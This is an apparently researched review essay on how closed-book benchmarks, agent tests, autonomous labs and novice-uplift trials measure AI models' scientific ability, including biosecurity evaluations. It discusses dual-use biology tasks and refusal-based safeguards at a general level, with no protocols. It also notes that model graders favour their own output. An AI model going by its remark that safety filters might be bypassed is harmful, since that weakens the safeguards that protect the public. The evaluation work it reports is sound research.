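The private tasks are a stronger safeguard against leaked answers because they come from unpublished laboratory work on antibodies, reaction conditions and battery electrolytes. Twelve of the 13 configurations ranked these experiments better than chance. The 11 configurations with at least nine private scores averaged 0.33 on the private tasks and 0.32 on the public ones, so there is no sign that leaked answers greatly inflated the public scores. The comparison is rough because the private tasks are few and Tu and colleagues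 did not select them for difficulty.

Two private tasks closely resemble the solvent example. Both use solutions of the same lithium salt, each in a single solvent. Agents ranked ten solutions by conductivity and eight by electrochemical window, the range of voltages a solution can withstand. All 13 configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on conductivity. On the window, the 12 that produced a ranking scored between −0.55 and 0.07. The agents had the same software, hardware and time for both tasks, so how they operated their tools probably doesn't explain the gap. They may have lacked a good rule for predicting the window, or the voltages that define it may be hard to measure consistently.

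### What the agents chose to rank by

More work did not produce better rankings. The agents made 227,103 tool calls in 1,155 scored public runs, about 197 per run. Scores had no detectable relation to the number of calls, run time, web use or GPU use. Most of these comparisons are weak, because agents chose how much work to do and may have worked longer on harder problems. The best evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which Tu and colleagues ran at two effort settings. At the higher setting, it typically took 4.8 times as long and scored 0.022 lower, and the 95% interval rules out a gain of more than 0.031.

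The agents' rankings correlated with one another at 0.52 on average, and with the measurements at 0.33. If their errors were independent, two agents that each correlated with the measurements at 0.33 would correlate with each other at only about 0.11 (0.33²), or slightly more because some tasks are easier than others. The agents must therefore share much of their error. Crashes and misread files would tend to produce different mistakes in different runs, so the shared errors more likely come from beliefs the models share or from chemistry software with the same limitations.

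Tu and colleagues identify one such belief. When experiments differed in a numerical condition such as temperature, agents tended to assume that the result would rise or fall steadily with it. A quarter of the agents' rankings followed the condition almost exactly, while 11% of the measured orders did. The experts who built the benchmark had avoided experiments with a steady trend, so the assumption may work better in ordinary research.

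Agents can waste hours of competent calculation through a poor choice of what to calculate. One task was to rank eight light-emitting molecules by quantum yield, the share of absorbed light that a molecule re-emits. All 13 configurations ran quantum-chemical calculations. Five ranked the molecules by the processes that drain energy before it can be emitted as light, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked mainly by how strongly each molecule emits, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Emission strength is relevant, but the yield depends on how strong emission is relative to the losses.

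Agents also made mistakes in operating tools. On a task about cobalt catalysts, three agents used the same kinds of calculation and scored 0.829, −0.429 and −0.429. One agent had built a molecule with the wrong three-dimensional arrangement, and another had left out hydrogen atoms even though its software reported them missing. More than a third of the runs that started a GPU calculation hit a GPU error.

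The scoring also removed some operating failures. The grader rejected 94 public submissions for not following the required file format, and Tu and colleagues repaired them before calculating the main scores. With refusals left out, Claude Opus 5 ranked second after the repairs, but ninth when rejected files counted as −1. The repairs make sense if the aim is to measure scientific prediction, but they mean the main scores don't measure how often an agent would fail to deliver a usable answer.

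*Science Prediction Universe* has no condition without tools, so it cannot show how tools affect performance. In a few runs, including 17% of DeepSeek's, the agent never used the search tools, but it had chosen not to search and could still run code. The closest substitute is to compare the agent's first complete ranking with its final one. In the 317 runs where the agent changed its ranking, the average change in score was 0.001. Work after the first ranking therefore made little difference to the score on average, but the agent may already have used tools to produce that ranking.

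The rules may also have limited how much tools could help, because agents could not use published results from the same type of experiment or fit a model to them. A chemist predicting an additive's effect would look for that kind of result. SciPredict's models, which had no tools, also had difficulty predicting the results of real experiments, but the two tests use different questions and scores.

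### Closed-book questions and agent performance

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a closed-book score predicts an agent's success. They ran three models in two harnesses on tasks from eight domains, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. One harness was the ReAct loop, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text. The other used structured tool calls, which the API extracts from the model's output. For each domain, they also wrote 20 to 29 multiple-choice reasoning questions, which amount to a small closed-book test.

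Ríos-García and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of whether each run succeeded. Reasoning ability, estimated from the multiple-choice questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variance the model explained. The task's domain and difficulty accounted for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. They conclude that the language model largely determines how well an agent does and that the harness contributes little.

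The 41.4% is less clear-cut than it looks. Each ability estimate is for one model in one domain, so it can also pick up differences between domains. The comparison covered only three language models and two harnesses, both simple loops with the same tools. The statistical model also gave the harness a single effect shared by all three models, so it could not represent a harness that suits one model and severely hampers another. The table, which gives results on the easiest version of three kinds of task, shows why this limitation matters.

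| Correct or successful (%) | Reasoning questions | Agent in ReAct | Agent with structured calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying ions: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 60 | 56 |
| Identifying ions: GPT-OSS-120B | 60 | 16 | 16 |
| Identifying ions: GPT-4o | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Molecular simulation: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 53 | 80 |
| Molecular simulation: GPT-OSS-120B | 95 | 7 | 60 |
| Molecular simulation: GPT-4o | 95 | 7 | 13 |
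| Building surfaces: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Building surfaces: GPT-OSS-120B | 86 | 0 | 100 |
| Building surfaces: GPT-4o | 90 | 87 | 100 |

To identify ions, an agent has to choose chemical tests and work out which ions would explain the results. The three models ranked in the same order on the multiple-choice questions as they did as agents, and the harness made almost no difference. In molecular simulation, the models had identical scores on the questions but very different success rates as agents. GPT-OSS-120B failed every surface-building attempt when it used ReAct and succeeded every time when it used structured calls. Its knowledge of chemistry was the same in both, so the failures must have come from how it worked with the harness. There were only three surface-building tasks, but a change from 0% to 100% is too large to dismiss.

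### Evidence that agents gather and ignore

Ríos-García and colleagues also examined how the agents reasoned by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a sample of ReAct runs as, for example, forming a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered some evidence that it didn't use. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. People who checked 25 of the runs agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

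These habits do not explain success and failure very well. Agents ignored evidence more often on routine workflows (82% of runs), where the best ones did well, than on tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), where they did badly. Following a known procedure may not require much weighing of evidence, so ignoring it may do little harm there. The labels also cover only the reasoning the agents wrote down. Applying the same labels to working chemists' notes would show whether 68% is unusual.

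An agent can reach a right answer through poor judgement. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes coding agents that tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In four of 20 attempts with the main model, and four of eight attempts with two other models, the agent's result looked right but its reasoning broke down when conditions changed. A test that graded only the result would have missed all eight failures, though the numbers are small.

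Experts also marked mistakes by hand in 773 runs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-4o, they marked 809 cases of repeated tool calls that added nothing new and 322 cases of wrong reasoning. For Claude, the stronger model, they marked 656 cases of repeated calls and 651 of wrong reasoning. Claude wrote out more of its reasoning, so the experts had more reasoning in which to find mistakes. Even so, the figures fit the idea that judgement accounts for a larger share of mistakes as models get better at operating tools.

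### Taking away the instructions

If agents mainly have trouble choosing a method, telling them which one to use should help a lot. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 research projects in 11 fields. It ran 18 combinations of model and harness on each project, varying the amount of guidance but keeping the data and grading the same.

The average score was 50.9 out of 100 with full instructions, 29.1 with only a description of the method, and 26.6 with no method. Adding irrelevant information to the last version made almost no difference. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from removing the detailed procedure, and having to choose the method lowered the average by only another 2.5 points. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, scored 49.6 with the method and 51.6 without it.

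This may not mean that execution is the problem rather than judgement, because the detailed instructions contain scientific content as well as steps to follow. One project asks agents to predict how a pattern will develop. The full instructions give the equation that governs the pattern and explain how to solve it on a computer. The shorter version describes the kinds of terms in the equation and suggests some suitable solvers. An agent with the shorter version has to work out the equation itself, which takes both scientific judgement and programming skill.

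The agents could run code but had no external tools, so they could not look up a solver's formulas as a scientist would. Some of the 21.8 points lost when the detailed procedure was removed may therefore reflect gaps in parametric knowledge that a literature search could fill. Full instructions may also have helped agents match details of the reference solution that would differ slightly under another sound approach.

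*ASI-Bench* also shows a larger harness effect than the 1.5% that Ríos-García and colleagues found. Kimi K2.7 averaged 19.7 in Kimi Code and 27.3 in Claude Code, while the newer Kimi K3 scored about the same in both. Within Claude Code, the models ranged from 23.3 to 50.3. The choice of model mattered more overall, but a poorly matched harness lowered some models' scores by a quarter or more.

### Tasks where an agent can check its work

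These results conflict less when we consider what an agent can check before it answers. In the tasks that Shen and colleagues built, and in routine simulation work, a suitable procedure exists and the software usually reports an error when a step fails. Agents fail at these tasks by ignoring the error or formatting a tool call incorrectly. A better harness can fix some of these problems, and so can a little help. Ríos-García and colleagues improved agents' results on a routine machine-learning task by giving them only the first one or two steps of a successful run, but agents identifying ions or working out molecular structures improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

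Many research projects have no set procedure but still provide a way to test an idea. In the pattern-prediction project, an agent can compare its equation with the observed data and try again if they do not match. Extra reasoning is useful in that situation, and a higher effort setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average on *ASI-Bench* from 40.9 to 51.6 when it had no guidance about methods. Higher effort did not help GPT-6 Astra on *Science Prediction Universe*, where agents get no measurements to compare with their rankings. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different models. But the lack of measurements would explain why hours of calculation brought so little, since an agent gets no warning when it has chosen the wrong quantity to calculate.

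The agents identifying ions could run more chemical tests, yet they often settled on an answer without testing it. Better tools would not fix this, because being able to check an answer helps only if the agent does so.

A closed-book test should therefore predict an agent's results best when the main difficulty is deciding what matters, as in identifying ions, and worst when the main difficulty is getting software to run, as in molecular simulation. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from three models and a few dozen questions per domain.

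*Science Prediction Universe* could provide a much better test by adding two conditions. In one, the models would rank the same experiments without tools, which would take little compute because each answer is only a short list. In the other, agents would keep their tools and be told which physical quantity matters most for each result. If scores rose sharply with that hint, the agents' main weakness would be judgement. If scores barely changed, either the agents would be struggling to calculate the quantity or their software would not be accurate enough to predict the result.

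## What memory, laboratory results and real work add to a test

A research project can last for months, and much of it may happen at a laboratory bench. A model answers a closed-book question in minutes, and most agent tests run entirely on a computer and end within hours. To predict how a system would perform over a whole project, a tester also needs to know how the system uses its earlier records, how it responds to experimental results, and whether its instructions work on real equipment.

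### The right record and the wrong conclusion

Pan and Chen (2026), in *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, study a failure in which an agent has the right record from its outside memory but uses it wrongly. This failure is less obvious than not finding the record.

Their example is a pair of notebooks that both truthfully report p = 0.03. This means that a result at least as extreme would occur only 3% of the time if there were no real effect. In one notebook, the researcher chose the outcome and the sample size in advance. In the other, the researcher looked at twenty outcomes and stopped when one of them crossed the threshold for significance. If none of the twenty effects were real and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would be

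1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

The first result can support a claim, but the second can only suggest a hypothesis to test. An agent that searches its memory for the p-value will find the same number for both.

Pan and Chen's SciValidityBench has 64 tasks built on mistakes of this kind. For example, an agent may treat a plan as fixed in advance when the researcher had already seen the outcome, pool two measurements that share a name but not a definition, or read a blank as zero when the instrument had failed. For each task, a program generates ten short histories, and the model picks from a list of permitted actions. Pan and Chen gave the histories to four small open models in several forms.

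| Valid decisions (%) | Full history | Retrieved records | Records linked by sequence | Implications written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 98.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 90.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.6 | 58.6 | 56.6 | 67.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 48.0 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 57.0 |

In the last column, a program had worked out what the records jointly imply, for example that someone saw the outcome before locking the plan. This raised scores by 9.2 to 18.8 points compared with the linked records, although it added no new observations.

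Pan and Chen conclude that retrieval alone does not produce this gain, but their test of retrieval is weak. The 640 histories contain 1,920 records, an average of three each, and the retriever could return up to five chunks, so it probably returned the whole history most of the time. The test therefore does not measure how well search would work in a notebook with thousands of entries. Even with the full history, the models got between 20% and 52% of their decisions wrong, so having every record in view is not enough.

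The program that wrote out the implications also did much of the work of solving the tasks. It followed rules that Pan and Chen had written for each task, and in 22 tasks its output overlapped exactly with one of the actions. Without those tasks, the gain was 8.3 to 14.8 points. Compared with a prompt of exactly the same length that gave only the bare facts, writing out the implications still raised Qwen's and Mistral's scores by about 19 points, but it made almost no difference to Gemma's and lowered Phi's by 29.5. A different layout of the same content then raised Phi's score by 48.8 points, so the layout of a weak model's memory can matter more than its content.

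Today's leading models may draw these inferences without help. SciValidityBench also tests only how a model reads a memory that somebody else wrote. An agent that keeps its own notebook has to decide what to record. If it writes down the p-value but not the other nineteen outcomes, no later reader can tell from the notebook that the result was one of twenty.

A memory of earlier attempts should also let an agent improve with practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July, there was little evidence that they learned from experience. Playing a board game differs greatly from laboratory work, but a single closed-book answer could not have shown whether the models improve with practice.

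### Results returned between rounds

The OpenAI announcement *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. On that view, the ability worth testing is how well a model uses the results of one experiment to design the next.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory, tried to find a mixture of ingredients that would make a standard test protein as cheaply as possible. The reaction has many ingredients and uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed nearly 30,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. Robots prepared them on small plates, measured the protein and returned the results.

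| Round | Mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from its weights alone |
| 1 | 1,656 | It received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 3,586 | Staff began adding ingredients it had suggested |
| 3 | 3,211 | It got internet access, code tools, a paper on the best known mixture and more detailed data; staff improved the DNA template and cell extract |
| 4 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 3 |
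| 5 | 7,809 | A new method of scoring designs |

The lowest cost per gram of protein fell in every round. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published mixture. It cost about 23% less per litre and yielded 27% more protein.

Round 0 is close to a closed-book test with a laboratory as the grader. It measures how good GPT-5's first designs were, but not what GPT-5 would do with the results. Two models could start with equally good mixtures, and one might then drop an ingredient that had failed while the other kept it. To measure the value of feedback, a tester would have to compare two series of experiments:

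effect of feedback after r rounds = S(r rounds, results returned) − S(r rounds, results withheld)

Both runs would have to use the same model, tools, ingredients and number of mixtures. Withholding the results from the model in one run is necessary because the best of 10,000 mixtures will usually beat the best of 1,000 even if the model learns nothing.

Smith and colleagues ran only the first series and changed much else during it. The jump in round 3 could have come from the paper, the tools or the better cell extract as easily as from earlier results. Round 1 is better evidence that earlier results helped. GPT-5 still had no tools or new ingredients and tried fewer than a quarter as many mixtures as in round 0, yet it found cheaper ones with similar yields. However, staff had changed some stock solutions during round 0 because results for identical mixtures varied too much.

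Feedback from an experiment can also mislead. Most of the results came from 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from small tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen. The cheapest mixture and another one both yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes. On the plates they yielded 0.29 and 0.72, although the 0.72 result was very variable. The $698 figure comes from another laboratory's published results rather than a side-by-side run, so some of the saving may be due to differences between the laboratories.

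GPT-5's memory did contribute. Before GPT-5 had seen the paper on the best known mixture, it suggested several of the ingredients that had made that mixture cheap. A closed-book test could have detected this knowledge, but it could not have shown whether the ingredients would lower the cost in this laboratory.

### ABC-Bench and a robot

In the Ginkgo study, software turned GPT-5's designs into instructions for the robots. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write such instructions themselves. Its three tasks need both biology and programming. One is to design pieces of DNA that join into a given sequence, and another is to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join them. The third is a dual-use task about screening DNA orders. Agents could run code, and for two of the tasks they could also search the web.

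Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of Python. On the design task, the biologists averaged 33% and the eight models averaged 70% to 100%, not counting refusals, which were common. On the robot program, the biologists averaged 20% and the models 51% to 100%, again not counting refusals. On the screening task, which had no published procedure to follow, the biologists scored 22% and the models that answered scored 39% to 78%.

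The gap probably exaggerates the models' lead. A biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated program or by hand, not by writing Python, and some of the low scores came from coding errors. The biologists could spend up to five hours on each task. They spent 175 hours in total, close to the combined limit for all submissions, so some may have run out of time. Each task paid $200 regardless of score, as long as the effort was reasonable. Liu and colleagues suggest that future human participants should use their ordinary tools, for the same reason that AI agents are tested with tools.

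They also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's deck and the locations of the materials. When a program failed to run, the assistant sent back the exact error message, and the model usually fixed the problem in one attempt. All three experiments produced DNA with the expected sequence. That is a small sample, since a method that works half the time would succeed in all three experiments one time in eight.

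The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues think this was because the agent in the simulated test did not always use its simulator to check its program, whereas the laboratory assistant kept returning errors to it until none were left. If so, the difference came from the harness. A tester who relied on the simulated score would have underestimated what the model could do with a person passing on error messages.

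### Novices with a chatbot, on a computer and at the bench

Two trials from February 2026 compared novices who had the internet and language models from 2025 with novices who had only the internet.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people computer-based problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. Only ten participants, none with a science background, did the question-and-answer tasks, while the other 47 worked on the long design and coding tasks.

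On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with models beat the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many benchmarks, though, the models did better alone. On LAB-Bench questions, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with models scored 42.2%. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with novices scoring 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models can work well together on such questions. But a few participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the models working alone answered in a single attempt, so leaked answers and search may explain part of the novices' lead.

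Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the comparison in a laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA. Together the tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people who could use models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

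So few people finished that the result is weak evidence for or against a benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who fails an early step is also missing from the later ones.

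The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059, one-sided test). Participants with models also finished about six days sooner. Odds ratios compare the two trials more fairly than ratios of success rates, because a 55% success rate cannot triple. The odds ratio for growing cells is about 1.8, well below the 4.16 for computer tasks.

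Hong and colleagues' records suggest some reasons for the smaller effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice could not easily tell. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better tools might reduce such errors, as they did on LABBench2, but they would help less with a novice who contaminates the cells.

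### Reading the scores as evidence of risk

AI companies use biology tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release, and both Anthropic and OpenAI refer to ABC-Bench tasks in their model reports. Underestimating a model's abilities is a more serious mistake than overestimating them, because the developer may release a dangerous model rather than add safeguards it did not need.

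A low closed-book score therefore gives little reassurance, because the same model may do far better with tools, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the geochemistry questions. A low score with tools is more reassuring, but only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. The o4-mini agent that skipped its own simulator, for example, would have looked weaker than it was. Refusals can also hide ability, because the score then depends on a filter that someone might bypass. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of the novices with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

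Testing people with a model's help can still understate what an agent acting alone might do on the same questions. This happened in Zhang and colleagues' study, where novices often did worse than the models they were consulting.

A high score on a computer-based test shows that the system can supply a correct answer or design, but someone still has to carry out the work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of each group learned to grow cells, yet only about one person in seventeen completed the core tasks. Multiplying a benchmark score by an assumed rate of laboratory success would not correct for this, because the hard steps depend on one another and on skills the benchmark does not test.

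The laboratory trial doesn't prove that models are safe, either. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate worst-case risk or what happens when a model comes with specialised tools. Its participants were beginners with four hours of training in using language models, and the models they used are now well over a year old. The same models may help a trained biologist more, or at least differently, because a biologist can recognise bad suggestions and ask better questions.

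*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, argues that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It points to a case that neither trial covers, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The Ginkgo study and the robot experiments show that parts of this arrangement work for harmless tasks. But specialists ran both, prepared the materials and fixed what went wrong. Nobody has yet shown how far a novice would get.

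A developer could sensibly start by running cheap closed-book tests on every model and treating a high score as a reason to investigate further, though a low score should not end the inquiry. The developer would then test the model as an agent, with good tools and its safety filters off, and reserve laboratory trials for models that already show worrying results on a computer. An eight-week trial is too slow to keep up with model releases, so its main use is to check how much the cheaper tests can predict.

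### Near-equal models on real work

Scores can also be a poor guide to ordinary office research. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as analysing data, planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the score is the percentage of the requirements for an employee's work that the model's work meets. Epoch AI would be willing to hand a task over to a model that scored 100% on it.

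In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the work tasks. Their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, were also close, at 164 and 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

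The 17-point gap may depend heavily on which tasks Epoch AI chose, because the work of one small organisation cannot represent research in general. At a chemistry company, the gap might be smaller or reversed. Still, someone choosing between the two models for work like Epoch AI's would have learned almost nothing from the index.

One of the October mistakes resembles those in SciValidityBench. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent had used its tools well enough to complete the experiment and had the correct count of failures, but it reported them as a key finding about the models' abilities when the low budget had caused them.

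A reviewer who knew the set-up could catch this, but a model used as a grader might not. Kelly Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to keep grading such tasks by hand, although hand grading makes the test slow and expensive to repeat.

Comparing the average across rounds also requires care. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay at 65% while models take over more of the work.
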